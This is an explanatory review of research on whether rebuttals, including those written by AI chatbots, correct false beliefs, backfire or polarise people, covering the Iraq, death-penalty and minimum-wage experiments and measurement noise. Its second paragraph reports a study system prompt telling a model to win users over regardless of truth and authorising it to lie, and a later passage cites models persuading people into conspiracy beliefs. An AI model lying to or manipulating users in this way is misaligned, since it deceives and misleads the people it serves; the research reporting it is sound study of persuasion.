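# Do AI-generated rebuttals change minds, and in which direction?

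## What counts as a changed mind, and how it is measured

An AI-generated rebuttal is a message or conversation in which an AI system gives reasons against a specific claim that a person believes, such as that the moon landings were staged or that a vaccine causes autism. Psychologists and political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether such arguments, from any source, move people toward the evidence or make them resist it more. The question now extends to chatbots, which can answer almost anyone on almost any subject. It also matters to AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. That method relies on people moving toward the better-supported side.

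The AI systems in this research are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text, including replies in a conversation. Researchers steer a model with a system prompt, written instructions that come before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The prompt printed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) instructs the model to win the user over to one answer whether or not it is correct, to build rapport and to keep its messages short. It includes the words "You are authorised to lie directly to the user". Changing a few lines would instruct the same model to argue people out of false beliefs. Results about AI persuasion therefore describe a model under particular instructions, and public chatbots run under different ones.

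### The possible outcomes

Five terms cover what can happen to people who receive a rebuttal.

| Outcome | Meaning | What researchers must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A belief moves toward what the evidence supports | People who received the rebuttal and similar people who did not |
| Backfire | The rebuttal causes a belief to move away from the evidence | The same two groups; the difference has the opposite sign |
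| Attitude polarization | Opposed groups end up further apart after receiving the same information | The distance between the groups, with and without the information |
| Parallel updating | Opposed groups move in the same direction, toward the information, and stay roughly as far apart as before | Each group's own movement |
| Exhaustion | People discount true and false claims alike, tire of argument, or avoid it | Reactions to true claims as well as false ones, and willingness to go on listening |

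Some papers call backfire "backlash" or a "boomerang effect". *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reserves the term for cases where belief in a falsehood ends up higher than it was before the correction, or higher than among people who received no correction. Under this definition, a correction has not backfired if someone dismisses it and believes the falsehood as much as before, or accepts it but returns to the old belief a month later.

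Exhaustion, or growing distrust of everything, is the outcome a study can most easily miss, because it looks like success if researchers ask only about falsehoods. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that taught viewers to recognise manipulative techniques, and some viewers became worse at judging content that was not manipulative. The effects were small, but researchers could not have detected them by testing viewers on manipulative content alone.

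### Beliefs, attitudes and actions

A factual belief is about something that is true or false regardless of what anyone prefers, such as whether a fire could have weakened a particular steel beam. A policy attitude is about what ought to happen, such as whether a country should adopt a flat tax. Strictly speaking, only a factual belief can be corrected. An experiment can show that people's policy attitudes moved toward or away from a message, but evidence alone cannot determine what those attitudes should have been.

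Feelings about the person making an argument are also distinct from attitudes towards the issue. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, gives the example of an imaginary uncle who argues for a wall on the Mexican border over Thanksgiving dinner. His progressive relative ends the evening one point less favourable to the wall on a 100-point scale, five points more favourable to other spending on border security, and 82 points less fond of the uncle. The relative would probably call the conversation a total failure, even though the uncle's arguments increased their support for other border spending. People's reports that an argument annoyed them, or that they rejected it, are therefore poor evidence of whether it changed their views.

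Behaviour may not follow from either beliefs or attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points over a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Across eight persuasion strategies, the researchers found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing (r = 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for shifting attitudes but the worst for producing signatures. The first experiment had fifteen conditions and an r of 0.05. Both experiments compared too few conditions to rule out a moderate link, but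 a change in what people say they believe is still a weak basis for predicting what they will do.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, defines these as experiments within a survey, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to treatments. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so a later difference between them reflects the treatment's effect plus some noise.

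Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used a design that many AI studies share. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who had named a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above. In the second of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some of these people to a debunking dialogue, a text conversation in which the AI argued against the theory with reasons and evidence. They assigned others to a control dialogue about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the original statement again. Average belief fell by 14.6 points on this scale after the debunking dialogue and by 1.4 points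 after the control dialogue.

Some studies add a follow-up survey weeks or months later to see whether the change lasts. Others add a stage for ethical reasons. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants whom an AI had persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory had a second conversation, in which another copy of a model rebutted the false claims one by one. They then gave a third rating.

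The control group is needed because ratings change even without a rebuttal. Many people asked the same question twice will give slightly different numbers because of mood, inattention or a slip of the slider. Some of those who gave a very high number the first time overshot by chance, so their second answers will tend to be lower. This regression to the mean would make a worthless rebuttal look effective among strong believers. Among people who started with low belief, it pulls ratings up and produces an apparent backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues simulated both cases and found that false backfires were more likely when the same people answered the survey question inconsistently. In their review of the published studies, 37% of the measures that relied on a single question showed backfire, against 8% of those that combined several.

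Some apparent changes of mind may be measurement error. *Who is persuasive?* (Northwestern University, 2025) reports a study of ordinary arguments between people. Participants gave an opinion on an 11-point scale, saw an argument against it, and gave their opinion again. About 11% moved away from the argument's position. After comparing them with a control group of 500 people who answered twice without seeing an argument, the researchers concluded that the 11% was indistinguishable from measurement error.

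Even a good control group cannot reveal what a rebuttal did to one particular person. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, set out why. Each person has two possible final ratings, one after the rebuttal, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0), and the effect of the rebuttal on that person is the difference

Y(1) − Y(0).

For a false claim, a negative difference is correction and a positive one is backfire. Researchers can't observe the same person's belief both with and without the rebuttal, so they can estimate only the average difference, for everyone or for a subgroup such as Republicans or the most committed believers. If a rebuttal raises a group's average belief in a falsehood, it has backfired for at least some members, but if it lowers the average, it may still have backfired for a few.

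The choice of participants also limits what an experiment can find. Believers in the Costello study started at about 81 points, so their scores could fall by 81 points but rise by only 19. If people already near 100 came to believe more strongly, their scores could hardly rise.

### Participants who want to please

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* describes this as a misguided attempt to please the experimenter. In a debunking study, the researchers' hope is easy to guess, and participants who guess it will report less belief in the claim after the rebuttal. These demand effects would therefore exaggerate correction and hide backfire, so they cast more doubt on findings that rebuttals work than on findings that they fail or backfire.

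The available tests suggest that participants' wish to please researchers has only a modest effect on results. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers were looking for did not change the effects. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts* (Costello and colleagues), belief fell by 9.1 points among participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds and by 10.9 points among those not warned, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people on policy issues, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, but if participants were eager to please, it should have become more persuasive. However, a warning can also make people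 wary, so comparing warned and unwarned groups mixes the effect of wariness with that of wanting to please. Effects that persist for weeks are further evidence that participants are not just being polite, although some may simply remember their earlier answers and stick to them.

People who are asked the same question before and after the treatment may also want to appear consistent. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, the evidence usually cited to allay this concern comes from just six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

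### Reading the numbers

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average, and call the result d. In the second Costello experiment, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by about 13 points more than the control dialogue. The ratings beforehand had a standard deviation of about 15 points, which gives a d of 0.88. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) examined theories about the attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. Debunking dialogues lowered belief by about 7 points more than irrelevant ones, with d values of 0.38 and 0.37.

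The value of d depends on which standard deviation the change is divided by. In the first Costello experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation, when everyone had to be in the upper half of the scale, and 24.6 afterwards, when they could be anywhere on it. Dividing by the first gives a d of 0.70, and dividing by the second gives 0.44. The researchers divided by the average of the two and reported 0.54. Points are easier to interpret when two studies share a 0 to 100 scale, and d is best treated as a rough guide when comparing studies that use different scales.

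Every estimate is also uncertain because it depends on who happened to take part. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. For the d of 0.88, the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.07. Researchers call an effect statistically significant when its interval excludes zero, but as Coppock points out, even a trivial difference can be significant if the experiment is large enough. A small experiment can produce an interval that stretches from a sizeable fall to a sizeable rise, which is not evidence that backfire is absent.

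### When a wider gap is not backfire

Suppose Ann is 99% sure of a claim and Ben is at 50%. Both read a report against it, and both accept that such a report is half as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

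Ann's odds go from 99 to 1 down to 49.5 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Ben's go from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 2, or about 33%. Both moved toward the evidence by halving their odds, but the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to about 65. By the definitions above, each of them shows correction and the pair shows attitude polarization, but neither shows backfire. If a study reports only the distance between two groups, readers cannot distinguish this case from one in which believers became more convinced.

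Cal also starts at 50% but distrusts the agency that issued the report, and thinks it would be twice as likely to issue a denial if it had something to hide. The same rule moves Cal's odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%, which is backfire. Ben and Cal started with the same belief and read the same report, but ended 33 points apart, on opposite sides of 50%. Milder distrust can also weaken a rebuttal's effect. In Coppock's example, climate sceptics start at 1% and think the probability that scientists would report warming is 99% if it were real and 98% if it were not. A new report raises their belief to 1.01%.

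Jern, Chang and Kemp show in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* what separates Cal from the other two. If people agree on how probable the evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, they cannot move in opposite directions, however far apart they start. To move in opposite directions, they must also disagree about something else, such as the source. In one example, two managers see that a candidate for promotion is listed in a directory of notable people. One thinks the directory is reputable and becomes more confident in her. The other thinks it is disreputable and that only an unqualified person would pad a résumé with such a listing, and so becomes less confident in her.

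Bullock, in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion*, concludes from similar models that continued disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. Coppock goes further, arguing that a change of any size in any direction can be made to fit Bayes' rule, because the rule does not restrict what people believe about how the evidence relates to the claim. Experiments can establish which way a rebuttal moved people on average. Whether it was reasonable for them to move that way depends on what they had grounds to believe about the rebuttal's source, which a rating from 0 to 100 does not record.

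## Backfire: the claim that corrections strengthen false beliefs

Cal, the distrustful reader in the last example, became more convinced of a claim after reading a denial of it. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported the same reaction among real people and called it a backfire effect. Journalists cited the paper for years as proof that fact-checking does not work. If backfire were common, a chatbot that argued with millions of people about their false beliefs would entrench those beliefs. According to *The backfire effect* (Sippitt, 2019), a briefing for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, Nyhan and Reifler never found that backfire always happens, and they consider the effect "overstated and oversold".

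Researchers have proposed two ways in which a correction could strengthen the belief it attacks. One, worldview backfire, would occur when a correction threatens a belief bound up with someone's politics or identity. The person would think up counterarguments and end up with more reasons for the belief in mind than before. If this theory is right, backfire should be most common on issues people care about and for beliefs they hold strongly.

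Familiarity backfire would not require such a motive. In an example from Swire-Thompson and colleagues, the correction "apricot seeds do not cure cancer" has to mention apricot seeds and curing cancer together. People tend to judge claims they have seen before as truer, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. A reader who later remembers the claim but forgets the "not" will have learned the myth from its correction. This should happen most with unfamiliar myths and after a delay.

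### The Iraq experiment

In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock Associated Press report of a speech by President George W. Bush. It quoted Bush's real remark about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. For some participants, chosen at random, the article also described the US government's Duelfer Report, which documented the lack of weapons stockpiles and of any active programme to make them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that Iraq had an active programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons before American forces arrived.

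On average the correction made no difference. Very liberal students who had read the correction agreed with the statement less than those who hadn't, while students right of centre who had read it agreed with the statement more. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed, against 64% of those who saw one. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%.

These percentages come from only 33 conservatives. The counts must have been either 6 of 19 without the correction and 9 of 14 with it, or 7 of 22 and 7 of 11. In either case, the backfire would have disappeared if about four of the corrected conservatives had answered differently. Even if the correction had no effect, random assignment alone would produce a rise at least this large in about 7 to 9% of such experiments. The researchers' main analysis was more sensitive because it used the full five-point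 answers of all 130 students, and it showed a statistically significant rise among those right of centre.

Nyhan and Reifler attributed the rise to counterarguing. They doubted that distrust of the media explained it, because people who distrust a source should ignore it and keep their existing beliefs. Cal is a counterexample, since distrust gave Cal a reason to move the other way. In later experiments, the researchers tested the role of the source by attributing the same articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News. The label made no detectable difference, although they conceded that a name at the top of the page may have been too subtle.

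In spring 2006 the researchers repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler article and statement, in a study of 197 students. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The researchers suggested that the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, that conservatives now cared less about Iraq, or that the simpler wording left less room for argument. They then separately analysed students who had named Iraq as the country's most important problem. Among conservatives in this group, the correction did not reduce the belief, and the estimate was in the direction of backfire but not statistically significant. Only eight students were both right of centre and this concerned about Iraq.

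The same students also read about other issues, and a second correction backfired. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who read no correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67% of those who read one. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research persuaded conservatives and moderates but not liberals. Correcting a claim from a Michael Moore film had no notable effect. The original evidence for worldview backfire is therefore two corrections out of five, both among conservative students at one university.

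### Tests with thousands of people

Wood and Porter looked for backfire on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2016; journal version 2019). They chose polarised subjects, such as gun violence and crimes by undocumented immigrants, and corrected politicians of both parties. They included the original Iraq article and a claim similar to the tax-cut one, Donald Trump's promise that his own tax cuts would raise federal receipts. None of the 52 corrections backfired. On average, both liberals and conservatives who read a correction ended up closer to the facts.

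The effect of the Iraq correction depended on how the question was worded. As Sippitt recounts, Wood and Porter used both the original statement about hidden weapons and a plain one, that American forces did not find weapons of mass destruction after the invasion. The correction did not measurably change anyone's answers to the original statement. With the plain one, liberals moved toward the evidence and conservatives stayed where they were. On six other issues, more complicated statements weakened the correction's effect among conservatives but never reversed it. An earlier draft of the paper, with 8,100 participants, covered by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), did find backfire with the original Iraq statement. This was the only case among 36 issues, and simpler wording removed it.

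Nyhan and Reifler joined Wood and Porter to test corrections at the height of the 2016 presidential campaign, which addresses the possible objection that Iraq had cooled as an issue in the intervening decade. Sippitt describes their two experiments. One corrected Trump's claim, in his speech accepting the Republican nomination, that violent crime had risen substantially. The other corrected his claim about jobs moving to Mexico on the evening he made it in a televised debate. The corrections reduced misperceptions among both Trump's and Hillary Clinton's supporters. Trump's supporters thought the crime article was less accurate and less fair when it contained the correction, but their beliefs still moved toward the facts.

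In *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017), 1,776 Americans rated their belief in eight of Trump's statements from 0 to 10 in November 2015. Four were false, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. After each false statement, participants read a short explanation of why it was false, which cited a non-partisan source, and a reminder of the rating they had just given. They rated the statements again either immediately or a week later. Even Republicans who supported Trump lowered their belief in the false statements, although the reminder might have tempted them to repeat their first answer. They remained just as willing to vote for him.

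That experiment had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing corrections, so regression to the mean could hide a small backfire among firm believers. Wood and Porter avoided this problem by comparing people who saw a correction with people who did not. Guess and Coppock did the same and found no backlash in three survey experiments.

### Repeating a myth in order to deny it

The evidence for familiarity backfire was thin from the start. Its best-known source is an unpublished experiment in which people read a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour later, they misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts and thought less of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Researchers later advised journalists, teachers and science communicators to avoid repeating a myth when correcting it. *Can corrections spread misinformation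 to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports that when another team tested the flyer, it reduced misconceptions more than a version that gave only the facts.

Ecker and colleagues then tested the situation most likely to produce familiarity backfire, when a person first hears of a myth from its correction. They ran three experiments with 1,718 people, using little-known claims presented as social media posts. In the first experiment, one group saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim and marked it true or false without an explanation that might have helped people remember the verdict. A week later, participants answered questions whose answers would depend on whether they believed the claims, and the researchers compared them with people who had never seen the claims. The second experiment varied the delay, and the third varied how much else participants had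 to keep in mind as they read.

The first experiment showed a small backfire, but it compared only 92 people with 108, and the researchers acknowledge that it was somewhat too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Across all three experiments, they found substantial evidence against familiarity backfire. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, another team repeated a 2017 study in which correcting vaccine myths had appeared to backfire. They added a sheet listing only myths, labelled as myths, which should have been especially likely to backfire, and they measured each belief with several questions instead of one. They could not reproduce the effect.

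Autry and Duarte (2021) revived a narrower form of the idea, arguing that it is risky to deny something nobody has suggested, such as by mentioning in a story that a car was not blue. In their first experiment, people who read such a denial relied on the false detail more than people who read neither the detail nor the denial. That experiment used only one story, and the effect was not statistically significant in a second experiment with more stories.

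Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, point out that readers may take a pointless denial as a hint that the thing is true. They wrote news reports in which the denial concerned something that mattered, such as why a Tokyo football club had left out its star player. Some participants read only that the reason was not a failed drug test. The researchers ran three experiments with 1,156 people in total. Such denials did not backfire when participants answered questions immediately or a week later. For the third experiment, the researchers chose stories to make readers sceptical of the denial, and found mixed evidence of backfire.

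### The continued influence effect

Even when a credible correction does not backfire, people can go on using the false information in their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose one group reads only that a footballer will miss a match. A second group also reads that the player failed a drug test, and a third reads this followed by a statement that it was not the reason. Researchers ask everyone to suggest a headline or say what should happen next, and count the answers that assume drug use. In such experiments, the third group typically mentions drugs less often than the second but more often than the first.

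Prike and colleagues set out the two main explanations. The first is that people want a complete account of an event, so when a correction removes the cause without supplying another, they fill the gap with the original cause. The second is that memory keeps both the claim and its correction. A question brings the familiar claim to mind automatically, but remembering that it was false takes effort and gets harder over time.

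If people are filling a gap, a rebuttal written by a person or a chatbot should give them another explanation. Sippitt cites research suggesting that this works better than a bare denial. If people forget which claims were false, the rebuttal should make clear which claim is false. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which corrections that repeated the false claim worked better than corrections that avoided it, perhaps because readers noticed the conflict between the claim and the correction. The old advice to avoid repeating the myth would therefore have made corrections weaker.

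### How noise can look like backfire

Suppose 1,000 people all believe a false claim at exactly 60 points, and a rebuttal lowers the belief of every one of them by 5 points. Their ratings are imprecise, and each misses the person's real belief by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The change that researchers see in each person is

−5 + (error in the second rating − error in the first).

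The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, which is nearly three times the effect of the rebuttal. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 36% of these people will give a higher rating after the rebuttal than before it, even though it moved all of them toward the evidence. Without a rebuttal, half of the ratings would rise. Averaging four questions with independent errors would halve the size of the error and reduce the 36% to about 24%.

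Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, looked for this pattern in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims on a scale from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. The claims ranged from the politically charged, such as one about the gender pay gap, to the trivial, such as one that the British spread Marmite contains mainly meat. One group read a correction after each claim, and the other group read none. In the first experiment, 13% of people raised their rating by two points or more after a correction, and 24% did so without one. Without the uncorrected group for comparison, the 13% would have looked like backfire. No claim in either experiment produced significantly more of these increases with a correction than without.

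They also measured how reliable each question was by checking how closely the uncorrected group's first and second ratings agreed. The less reliable the question, the more often its correction seemed to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Reliability therefore accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation between claims. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly did not backfire more often, contrary to the worldview theory. In the second experiment, weakly believed claims produced more apparent backfire, as regression to the mean would predict. Low reliability need not mean that people answered carelessly. They may have had no settled opinion about Marmite, for example, but then they were unlikely to be defending a worldview.

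Noise affected the Iraq experiment in a different way. Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once, so no individual could appear to change. But in small groups a few stray answers can move the average a long way, and researchers who compare several groups on several single questions will sometimes find one that moved in the wrong direction. Worldview backfire has turned up almost exclusively in subgroups, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues show in their 2020 review that the subgroup has varied from conservatives in one study to Republicans with a strong interest in politics in another and right-wing participants who paid close attention in a third. If backfire were a stable trait, it should keep appearing in the same kinds of people.

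### Where backfire may still occur

Wood and Porter allow that certain questions might trigger backfire when partisan feeling is running high. A possible example is a 2012 experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel with about 900 people, which Sippitt summarises. It tested a correction of the claim by Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska, that President Obama's health reforms would create "death panels" to decide whether sick people's care should continue. Belief in the claim rose only among Palin's supporters who knew a lot about politics. The result fits the theory, because these people are the best equipped to produce counterarguments, but it is also another case of backfire appearing only in a subgroup.

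Some reported backfire effects concern intentions instead of beliefs. In two studies of vaccine myths, corrections reduced belief in the myths but also made the people most worried about side effects less willing to vaccinate. Swire-Thompson and colleagues report that a different researcher later repeated the flu vaccine study with identical methods and found no backfire of any kind.

Distrust of the source is a more promising explanation for the remaining cases. The sceptical readers in the third experiment by Prike and colleagues resemble Cal. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which fact-checks were more likely to backfire when they came from political opponents. If distrust is the cause, a chatbot's rebuttals would be most likely to backfire among people who think its makers want to mislead them. The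 corrections in these experiments mostly cited official statistics, experts or non-partisan institutions, so we can learn little from them about how people respond to a source they consider hostile.

Evidence on committed believers is also limited. The 2022 experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues used ordinary online participants and did not seek out followers of conspiracy movements such as QAnon. But most studies that reported backfire also used ordinary participants, so a shortage of extreme believers cannot explain why later researchers failed to find it.

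A chatbot can also produce far more arguments than a newspaper correction, and communicators once worried that too many counterarguments would cause an "overkill" backfire. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* reports that only one study had tested this directly, and it found that a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further.

Wack and colleagues tried to make their test more like everyday life. They showed people in the United States, France and South Africa fact-checks of real rumours about the 2024 Paris Olympics, including some about transgender athletes and security threats, and questioned them again after the Games. Among 680 participants, they found no evidence of backfire (d = 0.048). However, people who had seen a fact-check of a false claim were slightly more likely to think their fellow citizens would believe it (d = 0.125),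 presumably because they inferred that a claim in need of debunking must have some believers.

### Why false beliefs last

In a 2017 survey of 38 countries that Sippitt cites, about 20% of people believed that some vaccines are linked to autism in healthy children, and another 38% did not know. Scientists had been correcting this belief for years. Nyhan rejected backfire as an explanation for why such beliefs survive in a 2021 article, "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions", which Nyhan (2024) still recommends. On this view, corrections generally work, but their effects fade, and misperceptions persist for other reasons.

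There is good evidence that the effects of corrections fade. In the experiment with Trump's statements, part of the improvement had disappeared after a week. After President Obama published his birth certificate in 2011, false beliefs about his nationality became less common in the United States, then rebounded. Effects do not always fade so quickly. Sippitt also describes a study in which Nyhan and Reifler showed fact-checks to a representative panel of Americans during the 2014 election campaign and tested them in a later survey. Among politically knowledgeable people, correct answers were 17 percentage points more common in those who had seen the fact-checks than in those who had not. Among less knowledgeable people, the difference was 11 points. However, participants who answered a question about a fact-check wrongly had to reread the fact-check, which few people do at home.

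Corrections also face opposition outside the laboratory. In one of the 2016 campaign experiments, some participants read the crime statistics together with a quotation from Trump's former campaign manager disputing them. There was some evidence that the quotation weakened the correction among Trump's supporters. Many believers may never see a correction. Skeptical Science cites an analysis in which the 20% of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of all visits to fake news websites. A rebuttal that persuades most of its readers can still barely change public opinion if few believers read it and those who do soon hear the old claim again from someone they trust.

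## Polarization: whether opposing arguments drive people further apart

In most experiments, arguments have moved opposed groups in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. Polarization is still possible even if corrections rarely backfire, because evidence about policies is often mixed, and each side could accept the parts it likes, dismiss the rest and become more extreme. Groups do move in opposite directions when they learn which party supports a policy. There is also some evidence that people harden their stance when a message harshly attacks them over an issue they care about deeply.

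### The capital punishment experiment

The idea that balanced evidence polarises people owes much to an experiment with 48 Stanford University students. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published it in 1979 as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, and Guess and Coppock describe it in detail. The psychologists surveyed 151 students and picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. For each study, the students saw a card with the result, then a fuller account with criticisms and replies. They rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, and how far their own views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

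The experiment produced two findings that readers often treat as one. The first was biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it supports what one already thinks. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and that of the other study at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. The second finding was that both sides reported becoming more extreme after reading all the material. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

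Biased assimilation does not imply polarization. A reader can think a study is weak and still give it a little weight, and under Bayes' rule it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts much of what one knows. Both groups of students, for example, reported moving toward each study's finding when they had seen only the result cards, though further toward the finding they agreed with. They reported moving away from the study that contradicted them only after reading the details and criticisms.

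Self-reported change is weak evidence of real change. To report it accurately, people must remember their earlier view and work out how much of the change the study caused. Someone who found the opposing study unconvincing may say "I am now more convinced" to express that opinion. Several teams repeated the experiment but compared ratings from before and after it. According to Guess and Coppock, none of them found polarization.

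The original experiment also had no comparison group. All 48 students read one study on each side, so the psychologists could not tell how either study had affected anyone's views.

### Three experiments with comparison groups

Guess and Coppock extend their definition of an individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), to information on both sides of an issue. Y(pos) is a person's attitude toward a policy after reading information in its favour, Y(neg) after reading information against it, and Y(control) after reading neither. The effects of the two kinds of information are

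τ(pos) = Y(pos) − Y(control)

τ(neg) = Y(neg) − Y(control).

In Guess and Coppock's terms, a person shows backlash, or backfire, if information in favour of a policy lowers their support for it or information against it raises their support. Theories of motivated reasoning, which hold that people reason toward the conclusions they want, predict backlash when supporters read information against a policy and when opponents read information in its favour. Guess and Coppock therefore estimated the average effects separately for supporters and opponents.

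Their capital punishment experiment used updated versions of the 1979 materials but randomly assigned which evidence people read. It had 686 online participants, which *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects from 683. Each person read two studies, and each study found that the death penalty reduced crime, found that it increased crime, or was inconclusive. On a 7-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two studies finding that the death penalty reduced crime scored about one point higher than people who read two finding that it increased crime. The difference was almost identical for supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

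Support for the death penalty itself moved less. The same contrast in evidence made a difference of 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, also on a 7-point scale. Nearly all the movement among supporters came from evidence against their position. Each study against deterrence lowered their support by about 0.33 points, while each study in favour raised it by less than 0.02. Supporters started near the top of the scale, which partly explains why favourable studies raised their support so little, but not why unfavourable ones lowered it.

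Guess and Coppock separately analysed the 118 participants who read one study on each side, as the Stanford students had, and reproduced both of the 1979 findings. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted by 3.2 points, while opponents favoured the other study by 2.8 points. Supporters also reported moving 2.6 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 3.1 points further against it. But when the researchers compared people who had received different evidence, both sides had moved toward the evidence, even when the outcome was self-reported change. The missing comparison group therefore misled the original researchers more than the wording of their question did.

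In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 participants each watched two videos. The table shows how watching two videos on the same side, rather than one from each side, affected the federal minimum wage that people preferred. The actual federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour.

| Initial view of a higher minimum wage | Two videos in favour | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
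| Moderates | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| Supporters | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

All three groups moved toward the arguments they heard. However, opinions were more spread out after one of the four pairings of a video in favour with a video against than after two neutral videos (the standard deviation of the preferred wage was $4.28, compared with $2.77). Backlash could explain the wider spread, but so could arguments that moved some people much further than others in the intended direction.

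In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, Guess and Coppock ran the third experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Participants saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had either fewer or more gun deaths and assaults. An index of views on specific gun policies barely changed. When participants were asked directly about stricter gun laws, evidence against the laws reduced support by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. Support also fell by about 3 points among opponents, but that drop could easily be chance.

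Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. The exception was a tiny rise on the gun policy index, smaller than its margin of error. The researchers also looked for backlash by party, ideology, extremity and the importance people attached to the issue. They found one faint sign of it, among people who said gun control mattered little to them, which is the reverse of what motivated reasoning predicts. It disappeared once they adjusted for the number of comparisons. In the two experiments with a follow-up survey, weaker effects remained after at least ten days.

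### Parallel updating

Coppock later argued that this pattern is general. In the strong form of parallel updating, which Coppock calls persuasion in parallel, information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock concedes that this form is easy to refute. The weak form is that information does not move one group in its direction and another in the opposite direction, and none of the experiments in Coppock's book contradicts this. The typical effect of an opinion article or a video advertisement is about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and between a third and a half of it remains ten days later.

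In one of these experiments, participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, that argued for a 14.5% flat tax. Among 860 online workers, the article raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats, on a 7-point scale. Among 518 policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock treats the two parties' responses as qualitatively similar because all four groups moved toward the article's position. But Republicans liked the idea more to begin with, so their larger increase among the online workers widened the gap between the parties from a little over one point to well over one and a half, which is attitude polarization without any backfire. Judging by the standard errors, chance probably doesn't explain the wider gap among the online workers, but it could explain the smaller growth among the professionals.

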